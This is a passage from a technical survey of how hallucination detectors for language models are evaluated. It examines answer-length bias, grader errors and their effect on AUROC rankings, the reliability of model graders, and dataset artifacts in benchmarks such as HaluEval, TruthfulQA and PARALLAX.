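The dataset also includes a human answer to every earlier question. If the experimenter supplies these as the history, the model never builds on its own mistakes. Some experiments may not supply any history. The prompt that Yang and colleagues print for CoQA has places for the passage and the question, but not for earlier turns. They may have included those turns with the passage. If they did not, a follow-up such as "Who?" would be unanswerable, and we would learn little about hallucination from the resulting errors.

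Researchers have begun to build detectors and tests for longer exchanges, though these pose different tasks. *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) presents a detector that classifies whole conversations. It represents each conversation as a network, linking each turn to the next and to other turns that mention the same people or things, so it can use information from one turn when processing another. The paper reports slightly better performance than existing methods.

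*HalluDetect* (2025) checks legal chatbots for hallucinations one turn at a time, using the context relevant to each turn. Annotators then judge whether each flagged hallucination is real, using the context and chat history for that turn. The same sentence could be supported at one turn but not at another. CoQA avoids this complication by keeping the same passage throughout a conversation.

*DialFork* (2026) goes beyond factual errors to what it calls procedural hallucination, in which an assistant departs from the workflow it should follow. An assistant can do this without saying anything false, for example by changing a customer's account before checking the customer's identity. The detector must identify the turn where the dialogue first departs from the workflow, or report that it never does. In the streaming version, it must decide after each turn, before seeing the next. The benchmark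 measures how many turns the predicted turn is from the true one and counts false alarms on dialogues that follow the workflow. A method that scores one answer at a time would need a rule for combining its scores before it could be evaluated on DialFork, so its rank on CoQA is weak evidence of how it would perform.

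## Answer length and the grading of answers

TriviaQA answers are typically names and TruthfulQA answers are typically sentences, and models vary in how much text they add to either. These differences in length can change how detectors rank because length affects many detectors' scores and many graders' judgments. A grader's mistakes can then favour some detectors over others.

### One correct answer at two lengths

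Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". One model answers "Paris", and another answers "The capital of France is Paris, which is a city on the river Seine in the north of the country". Both answers are correct, but the second is twenty words long.

Sequence probability, the simplest likelihood detector, multiplies the token probabilities and, unlike perplexity, does not adjust for length. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer gets 0.9 and a 20-word answer gets $0.9^{20} = 0.12$, which makes the longer answer look far more doubtful.

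Perplexity averages over the tokens, so both answers get 1.11. But in a real sentence, grammar or the question makes many tokens highly predictable, and averaging over them can mask a name's low probability. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Lyon" with a probability of 0.3. On its own, the answer has a perplexity of 3.33. In a twenty-token sentence whose other tokens have an average probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.12, almost the same as for "Paris" alone. Averaging can therefore turn a bias against long answers into a bias in their favour.

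In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both biases in translations, summaries and answers to maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B translating from Czech to English, the slope of uncertainty against length, on normalized scales, was 0.47 for sequence probability and −0.07 for perplexity. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, left a much weaker trend in the opposite direction.

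Length enters the grader through the comparison with the reference answer. A common grader is ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If this series has $L$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}.$$

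Most studies use $F_1$, which combines the other two, and count an answer as correct if it exceeds a threshold.

| | "Paris" | The twenty-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 1 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L $F_1$ | 1 | 0.10 |

At the common thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, the grader labels the long answer a hallucination. Sequence probability also scores it as a likely hallucination, so the experiment counts a correct detection even though the answer contains no error.

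Answers much shorter than twenty words can also fail. When the reference is a single word, no answer of more than five words can reach 0.3. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris". Short wrong answers, however, can pass. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the number of episodes in a television season. The model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes", so the shared word alone produces an $F_1$ of 0.5.

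Grading by recall would remove the grade's dependence on length, because extra words don't lower recall. But it would also mark an answer correct if it listed ten cities, as long as the list included the correct one, Paris.

### Grader errors that preserve the order

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grader errors do not change the ranking of detectors if the errors are independent of the detectors' scores. Independence means that the correct answers the grader mislabels get the same range of scores as the other correct answers, and likewise for hallucinations.

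The proof needs two properties of the grader. PPV is the share of its "correct" labels that are right, and NPV is the share of its "hallucination" labels that are right. To measure AUROC, the experimenter in effect draws one answer with each label and checks whether the detector gives the second a higher score. If $A$ is the detector's true AUROC, there are four possibilities:

| The two answers | Probability | Chance that the second scores higher |
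|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | PPV × NPV | $A$ |
| Both labels are wrong | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | $1 - A$ |
| Both answers are correct | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| Both answers are hallucinations | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1).$$

If PPV is 0.95 and NPV is 0.85, the last factor is 0.8. Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 then have measured AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.70. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays the same as long as the factor is positive. The gap between the detectors shrinks, though, so a small test is less likely to detect it. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, a 2019 paper on training classifiers, contains an equivalent formula.

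The rule preserves order only within a dataset. The factor can differ between datasets, even for a grader with constant error rates, because PPV and NPV depend on the share of answers that are hallucinations. Suppose a grader mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of hallucinations. If half the answers are hallucinations, PPV and NPV are both 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. If only a tenth are hallucinations, half of the answers labeled as hallucinations are correct and the factor falls to 0.49. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of 0.78 on the first dataset and 0.67 on the second. With perfect labels, AUROC would not depend on the share of hallucinations.

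Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a simpler version for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-2p) + p.$$

This agrees with the general rule above when correct answers and hallucinations are equally common. With a tenth of the answers hallucinated, it would predict 0.78 in the last example, while the general rule gives 0.67.

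### Grader errors that change the order

The ranking of detectors can change when a detector's scores and the grader's errors both depend on answer length. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers and 100 hallucinations, and half of each are long. The grader labels every long correct answer a hallucination and makes no other mistakes. One detector measures only length, which is unrelated to correctness here. The other ignores length and has an AUROC of 0.75 against the true labels.

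| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Detector that ignores length | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Only the 50 short correct answers are still labelled "correct". Of the 150 answers labelled as hallucinations, the length detector scores the 100 long ones above the short correct answers and the 50 short ones level with them, so its AUROC is 0.83. The grader's errors are independent of the other detector's scores, so the previous rule applies to that detector. With a PPV of 1 and an NPV of two-thirds, its measured AUROC is 0.67, which means the useful detector now ranks below the useless length detector.

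Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is too high when the grader tends to mark down answers that the detector rates as likely hallucinations, and too low in the opposite case. The size of this error varies by detector, so the ranking can change. Answer length can change the ranking only if both the grader's errors and the detector's scores depend on it, because otherwise the errors are independent of the scores.

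Features other than length could also link a detector's score to an answer's grade. Rare words, for instance, may lower an answer's probability and also reduce its overlap with the reference.

### Eight detectors under seven graders

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They applied eight detection methods to answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters on four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, the only one with passages. They kept the answers and the detectors' scores fixed and changed only the grader, using seven types.

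Three of the graders count shared words: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the $F_1$ score from SQuAD. Two others, BERTScore and SentenceBERT, compare numerical representations of the texts. The remaining two are language models. AlignScore is a small model trained to detect whether one text is consistent with another. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, is given the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer right or wrong.

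The detectors' ranking changed from grader to grader, with sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moving the most. Baselines that scored answers only by their length in tokens or characters did well under most of the graders that compare words or representations, but came last under the two model graders.

To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each closed-book dataset. The two model graders agreed with them best, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires an answer to contain every word of the reference. These three also produced more consistent rankings than the other graders. The annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so the study tests whether a grader recognizes a match and cannot reveal errors in the references.

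Much of the trouble with the other graders comes from the choice of threshold. Earlier studies used ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. At some of these thresholds, a grader gives nearly every answer the same label and agrees with people no better than chance. No single threshold works everywhere, because the best one depends on the dataset and on how wordy the model is.

This freedom lets researchers pick a grader that makes a method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each detector ranked in the top three across models and question-answering datasets. They first averaged over several model graders, then used the grader and settings that most favored each detector.

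| Detector | Top-three places, average of model graders | Top-three places, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

Perplexity would look like a leading method in many papers if each author chose the grader after seeing the results. Researchers may also bias the comparison unintentionally by reusing a grader from an earlier paper that favors certain detectors.

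### The same answers graded twice

Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 as graders in more detail. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and told the models to answer "as briefly as possible". They ran the experiment both with five examples of short answers in the prompt (few-shot) and with no examples (zero-shot).

They checked the graders against people on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with three annotators per answer. The model grader's agreement with the annotators was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance (Cohen's kappa). The published precision, recall and agreement all fit these counts:

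| | Hallucinations flagged, of 70 | Correct answers flagged, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 |

Both graders catch nearly all the hallucinations, but ROUGE also rejects most of the correct answers. The researchers chose answers on which the graders disagreed, so these error rates are higher than they would be in a random sample. The sample must also include answers on which the graders agreed, since both caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations.

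The paper's best-known result is the drop in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the model grader. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the higher figure gives 31%. Perplexity loses about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

Grading errors that are independent of perplexity pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain why ROUGE, the worse grader, gives the higher value. ROUGE marks only 7.8% of Mistral's answers on this dataset as correct, whereas the model grader marks 39.0% as correct. If the model grader's labels were right and ROUGE's errors were independent of perplexity, an AUROC of 0.584 would fall to at most 0.56 under ROUGE.

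Answer length is the likely link. Each detector's scores were tested for correlation with the length of the answer. The detectors included eRank, which estimates how many dimensions an answer's activations effectively fill, and LogDet, a related measure based on the covariance of those activations.

| Detector | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
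| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| LN-entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

Some correlation between detector scores and answer length is legitimate, since wrong answers in these experiments are longer. But length only moderately separates wrong answers from correct ones, so a detector that responded to correctness alone would not reach a correlation of 0.8.

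The negative sign for Mistral casts doubt on the headline figure of 0.852. If perplexity falls as answers get longer, and ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations, perplexity should rank Mistral's answers backwards under ROUGE, giving an AUROC below 0.50. Yet none of the 216 AUROCs in the full results is that low. The researchers may have chosen each score's direction after seeing the labels, as in OpenHalDet. The 0.852 could then be a reversed 0.148. ROUGE would still be distorting the result, but anyone who treated higher perplexity as a sign of hallucination, as is normal, would have seen the lower score.

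The researchers also lengthened Mistral's answers without adding information, by repeating their sentences, and measured AUROC again under ROUGE. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and 0.964 with four. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.843 to 0.919 with four. The starting values match the main results for perplexity except on SQuAD, where the repetition test starts at 0.842 and the main results give 0.516, so one of those two figures is probably a mistake.

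The most striking change in rankings occurs with Mistral on the zero-shot version of TriviaQA. Semantic entropy ranks fifth of the six detectors under ROUGE and first under the model grader. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.06, although the questions, answers and detector scores are identical.

ROUGE also makes the datasets appear to disagree more than they do under the model grader. The paper's AUROCs give these rank correlations between NQ-Open and TriviaQA for the six detectors:

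| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 0.37 | 0.71 |

With Llama and no examples, the model grader gives the same order of detectors on SQuAD too. Correlations over six detectors are very imprecise, but all four comparisons agree in direction. The grader probably causes part of the apparent dataset effect in older studies. It cannot explain the whole effect, because rankings in OpenHalDet, which uses a model grader, also differ between datasets.

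### Is length a real signal?

The two studies seem to disagree about length itself. Under model graders, length ranks last for Santilli and colleagues, whereas Janiak and colleagues find that it rivals sophisticated detectors. These are the latter's AUROCs, averaged over their three datasets:

| Model and prompt | Length, ROUGE-L | Length, model grader | Semantic entropy, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
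| Llama, zero-shot | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Answer length does well with Mistral under ROUGE mostly because of the grader. When a model grades the answers instead, length still does better than chance and beats one to four of the six detectors, but it never beats semantic entropy. The contradiction is therefore smaller than it seems. Length would also rank lower against stronger detectors, such as the trained probes that Santilli and colleagues included.

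The prompts probably explain most of the remaining difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which prevents a model from replying with just a name when its confidence is high and discourages it from writing a paragraph when its confidence is low. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, which leaves more room for length to vary. They also tested four instructions, apparently with Mistral on TriviaQA, and the results show how much the instruction affects length. The lengths they report seem to be in characters.

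| Instruction | Median length, correct | Median length, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 16 | 46 | 0.697 |
| In few words | 16 | 43 | 0.698 |
| No instruction about length | 94 | 160 | 0.634 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196 | 197 | 0.604 |

When the model's answers are meant to be brief, the wrong ones are nearly three times as long as the correct ones. This difference disappears for long answers, perhaps because an output limit cut most of them off.

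Studies with other graders and tasks support this explanation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded answers by exact match, which allows little length bias. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths problems, where harder problems need longer answers, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, length scored 0.78 overall but 0.45 on targeted questions, where all the answers were short. In the analysis by Ielanskyi and colleagues, answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of cases even when models graded the answers.

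This explanation is the most likely one, but it is unproven because no one has run both prompts with the same detectors and graders. Another difference is that Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. Refusals such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" are longer than a name, which would help length as a detector. With the few-shot prompt, Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of the SQuAD questions. But length had its best few-shot score, 0.73, with Mistral on TriviaQA, where Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions, so refusals are at most part of the reason.

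In the table above, accuracy falls as the instructions call for longer answers. In its main text, the paper describes length as a contributing cause of errors, but in its appendix it argues that length is a consequence of the model's underlying reasoning and not a direct cause. These views are partly compatible. A longer answer contains more claims that could be false, but uncertainty can also lead a model both to write more and to make mistakes. When the researchers reworded 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be vaguer, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.56 and the average length of correct answers grew from 29 to 48 characters.

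### Short answers and corrections for length

The easiest way to reduce the problem is to make the model give short answers. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the share of Mistral's TriviaQA answers graded correct from 29% to 54% under ROUGE, but only from 65% to 70% under the model grader. Detector scores still depended on the grader, with perplexity at 0.74 under ROUGE and 0.64 under the model grader. Janiak and colleagues also note that models often ignore an instruction to be brief.

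Short answers remove most of the variation in wording that makes likelihood and sampling detectors less reliable, so a good result on one-word answers may not carry over to an assistant that writes paragraphs. Reducing TruthfulQA's answers to names would also change what the dataset tests.

Another approach corrects the detector. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to the uncertainty scores $u$ as a function of answer length $|y|$, then subtract it:

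$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha |y| + \beta).$$

An answer counts as suspicious only if its score is high for its length. Fitting the line that relates score to length requires no labels. Where length is truly related to quality, the method fits a second line to graded answers and adds that trend back, so the correction does not discard useful information.

The researchers scored each uncertainty measure by how much rejecting the most uncertain outputs improves the average quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. In translation, the correction raised the score of sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18 and that of perplexity by 0.02 to 0.05. On maths problems, it raised perplexity's score by 0.09 but had no effect on sequence probability's. It barely changed the score of lexical similarity, which depends little on length. The researchers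 did not test trivia or other factual questions, where the relation may not be linear.

Dividing by length is a cruder correction, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it made detectors worse in nearly all their settings. *UMAS* (2026), which introduces a detector for systems of several cooperating language models, also reports a lower AUROC when the detector uses per-token probabilities.

A researcher can instead leave the detector unchanged and compare only answers of similar length. *UMAS* does this by sorting questions into four groups by answer length and computing AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.66 to 0.56, and that of the paper's new detector fell from 0.74 to 0.69. The new detector's lead over the best competitor shrank from 0.12 to 0.08, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

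*U-Space* (2026) reports a larger effect on four datasets that include TriviaQA. The length of the model's written reasoning alone scored 0.686, nearly the same as a trained detector's 0.688. Controlling for length reduced the length score to 0.524 but lowered the score of the paper's own detector by only 0.018. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches correct and hallucinated answers by length on HotpotQA and SQuAD, which lowers the length baseline to between 0.50 and 0.53. Matching also makes the comparison less precise, because it discards answers that have no counterpart.

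Some signals turn out to be proxies for answer length. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after a correction for length. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside every new detector. This takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how much the detector adds.

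A detector that relies on length may score low after such a correction, but it will still catch real errors in an application where wrong answers really are longer. It is less likely to keep its rank on a dataset where all the answers have similar lengths. In Althoubi's experiments, the AUROC of length as a signal fell by between 0.08 and 0.22 when the test moved from one maths benchmark to four others, and in most of the models no other signal's AUROC fell more.

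### The weaknesses of model graders

Model graders agree with people better than word overlap does, but they also make errors, more on some datasets than on others. Janiak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 label the same answers. The two models' agreement, again measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94 on TriviaQA, 0.88 on NQ-Open and 0.85 on SQuAD, but only 0.71 on TruthfulQA. Janiak and colleagues considered the TruthfulQA labels too unreliable and left the dataset out of their study.

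The earlier rule gives a rough estimate of how grading errors affect AUROC. Suppose both graders err independently and equally often, and half the answers are hallucinations. The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is then the square root of kappa, which is 0.97 for TriviaQA and 0.85 for TruthfulQA. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 on both datasets would have a measured AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on TruthfulQA. The real loss could be greater, because the two graders are models from the same company and probably share some mistakes, which do not lower their agreement. OpenHalDet uses GPT-4o-mini for its labels, so some of the lower scores on TruthfulQA may come from the grading.

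Grading errors that correlate with a detector's scores are harder to rule out. If the same language model grades the answers and supplies a detector's score, it may make the same mistake in both roles, which makes the detector look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn of this but expect the effect to be limited as long as the grader rarely errs. A detector that relies on a model's stated confidence could also favor the same writing style as a model grader. Length bias seems to be weak in model judges but may not be zero. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the errors of a language model used as a detector had a correlation of 0.17 with text length.

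How the experimenter treats refusals can also affect the ranking. When a model refuses a fifth of the questions, a detector that recognizes refusals gets credit if they count as hallucinations, but none if the experimenter drops them, as OpenHalDet does.

A model grader's labels can vary with its prompt, and even between two runs with the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single grader, the resulting standard deviation of a detector's AUROC can reach 0.04, about as large as the sampling error on a TruthfulQA test. They propose computing the AUROC separately under $K$ combinations of grader and prompt and taking the average:

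$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k.$$

Averaging four graders roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share. The choice of grading model may matter less, since *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that its comparison of detectors stayed stable when the grader changed.

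Tasks with an exact check avoid the problem. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can verify whether a text meets formal constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues used a constrained-writing task of this kind to compare model graders with the true labels. Most graders failed to reproduce the true ranking of the detectors, because a text can meet all the constraints and still have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest graders came close, and only with a prompt written for the task.

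## Clues left by the way a dataset was built

The way a dataset was built can leave incidental differences, called artifacts, between its true and false answers. A detector can score well by picking up an artifact, without assessing whether the answers are true. Artifacts change rankings because some detectors can pick up a given artifact and others can't.

When a benchmark supplies ready-made answers, their wording can reveal the label. The correct answers in the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023) come from an older dataset, while ChatGPT was instructed to write the false ones. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example that asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The correct answer is New York City, while ChatGPT's false answer is a full sentence that repeats both addresses and places them in Albany. False answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct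 ones 2.3, so counting words is enough to detect most of the false ones.

An experimenter can also reveal the correct answer in the prompt. To test a probe on ready-made answers, researchers feed the text to a model and record its activations instead of having the model generate its own, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the prompt contains both answers, labeled as correct and hallucinated, the activations will reflect those labels and the probe only has to detect them.

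Some clues are in the question itself. A model that guesses is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions but nearly always wrong when the answer is a name. A probe that recognizes yes-or-no questions can therefore rank answers better than chance without using the answers.

### TruthfulQA with the questions hidden

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA offers one true answer and usually four or five false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, 2025) shows how much this helps someone guess the answer without seeing the question. One item asks whether water can become wine. The options are "no", a plain "yes", and two versions of "yes" that credit Jesus or miracles. If either of the longer versions were right, the plain "yes" would be right too. Only one option can be right, so both longer versions can be ruled out.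 Of the two that remain, "no", the correct answer, also stands out as the only option that isn't a form of "yes".

Random guessing is right 22% of the time on the 256 questions that Turner and Kurzeja analysed. They estimated that rules like these could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy. When they had a language model apply the rules without seeing the questions, it reached about 67%.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a revision, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. It pairs each question with one true and one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old, so the creators concluded that models had not gained much from the shortcuts. The higher scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because guessing is right 50% of the time on the new version. A model that knows 40% of the answers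 and guesses the rest would score 70% on the new version and 53% on the old one. Shortcuts could raise its old score well above 53% and still leave it below 70%.

The revised version also contains clues. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple classifier that separates true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715 without using the question. Its six features cover the answer's negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Negation matters most, and removing the negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592. Of the true answers, 25% open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This imbalance is partly natural, since the right response to a question about a myth is often "no".

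In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a language model trained to choose between the two answers without the question did even better, at 83%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge that the six features don't contain. For example, a language model may know that coughing cannot stop a heart attack, even without seeing the question.

Probes do learn these clues. *Judging by the Cover* trained probes on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length, while the true answer is a bare statement. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 27% of the new pairs, much worse than guessing, but in 63% of pairs written without regard to style. When it was trained instead on 476 TruthfulQA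 pairs selected to weaken the clues, its accuracy rose to 45% on the new pairs and was 61% on the others. Five of the nine probes improved significantly on the new pairs after this change in training. The high scores that Cho and colleagues got from probes on ready-made TruthfulQA answers may be partly due to the same clues.

### Twenty-two detectors and a text-only control

In *PARALLAX*, Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu set out to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from artifacts. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors with 11 other models. They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical dataset MedHallu and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, meaning that the prompt contains answer text. They class RAGTruth and HaluBench as "live", meaning that the model writes freely and someone labels the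 result afterwards.

As a control, they added a score based only on the text of the answers. If this score does as well as a detector that uses activations, the detector's result is not evidence that activations reveal hallucinations.

| With Llama-3.3-70B | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
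| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Answer expectation is a probe on the change in activations from just before the answer to just after it. DRIFT is a probe on the differences between four upper layers. The ranking varies a lot between datasets. SAPLMA, for example, ties for 11th place on HaluEval but comes second on TruthfulQA.

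In the most telling experiment, the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to the artifact, which probably explains most of it. But the model's own errors may be harder to detect than ChatGPT's deliberate ones. The new answers also needed new labels, and the paper doesn't explain how the authors assigned them.

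They conclude that most detectors are close to useless once the artifacts are removed, and that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the exceptions because both reach 0.91 on HaluBench. The warning about HaluEval is sound, but the rest of the argument has serious problems.

### Problems with the control and the scores

The printed formula for the control is

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

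where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. TF-IDF represents a text by its words, with more weight on rare ones, and the cosine measures how far two texts overlap. The formula gives one number per question, not one per answer. TruthfulQA contributes one true and one false answer to each question, so both would get the same score and the AUROC would be exactly 0.50. The published figure is 0.69.

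If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had instead compared each answer with the reference, a correct answer taken from the reference would match itself perfectly, and the control would score close to 1 on TruthfulQA. Neither method produces the published numbers, so it is unclear how they scored the answers. The HaluEval result is still credible because the six documented features in *Judging by the Cover* reach 0.973 on that dataset.

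*PARALLAX* flags a result as an artifact when it is within 0.05 of the control, but applies the rule unevenly. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is within 0.02 of the control, yet the paper lists it as the best "artifact-free" result. The rule also can't show why two scores are similar, since a detector could match the control while using different information. Reversing the clues, as in the experiment with flipped pairs, tests more directly whether a detector relies on them.

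The paper's text gives every detector an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and describes none as significantly better than chance. Its table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. With 100 test answers, a fifth of the 500, chance would produce AUROCs of roughly 0.38 to 0.62. The 0.78 is far outside that range, so either that figure or the text's description is wrong.

According to the appendix, the temperature was zero whenever a model generated text, which would make repeated samples identical and leave sampling detectors no variation to measure. INSIDE scores 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as a detector would if all its scores were tied. But activation variance also needs varied samples and does not score 0.50, so the appendix can't be right about every run. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the low scores of sampling detectors in this study are weak evidence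 of how well those detectors work.

### Who wrote the "live" answers

RAGTruth contains natural errors. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied documents and that people then annotated. According to *LUMINA* (2025), those models were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, none of these is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's human labels, they must also have used its answers, so Llama-3.3-70B was processing text that other models wrote. A low score in that setting doesn't show that a model's activations fail to reveal its own errors.

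HaluBench is further from live generation. Ravi and colleagues assembled it from six datasets:

| Source of HaluBench items | Number | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | Reference answers and ChatGPT's deliberate errors |
| Four other datasets, on finance, medicine and general reading | 4,000 | Half reference answers, half versions that GPT-4o altered to make them wrong |
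| RAGTruth | 900 | Natural answers from language models |

Only 6% of the items in HaluBench are answers that a model wrote in the ordinary way. Two-thirds come from HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu rejected because of its artifact. On that part of HaluBench, the six surface features alone reach 0.971. The 0.91 for SAPLMA and DRIFT is therefore poor evidence that they detect hallucinations once artifacts are gone. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows the text-only control at about 0.50 on live datasets, but the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

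SAPLMA's scores of 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.91 on HaluBench are also hard to reconcile. In a random sample of HaluBench, about 45% of the pairs that AUROC compares would consist of two HaluEval answers. If SAPLMA scored 0.54 on those pairs and ordered every other pair correctly, its total would be 0.79. To reach 0.91, it must have done much better on the HaluEval answers in HaluBench than on HaluEval itself, perhaps because the prompts presented them differently.

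### Transfer between the six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
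| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
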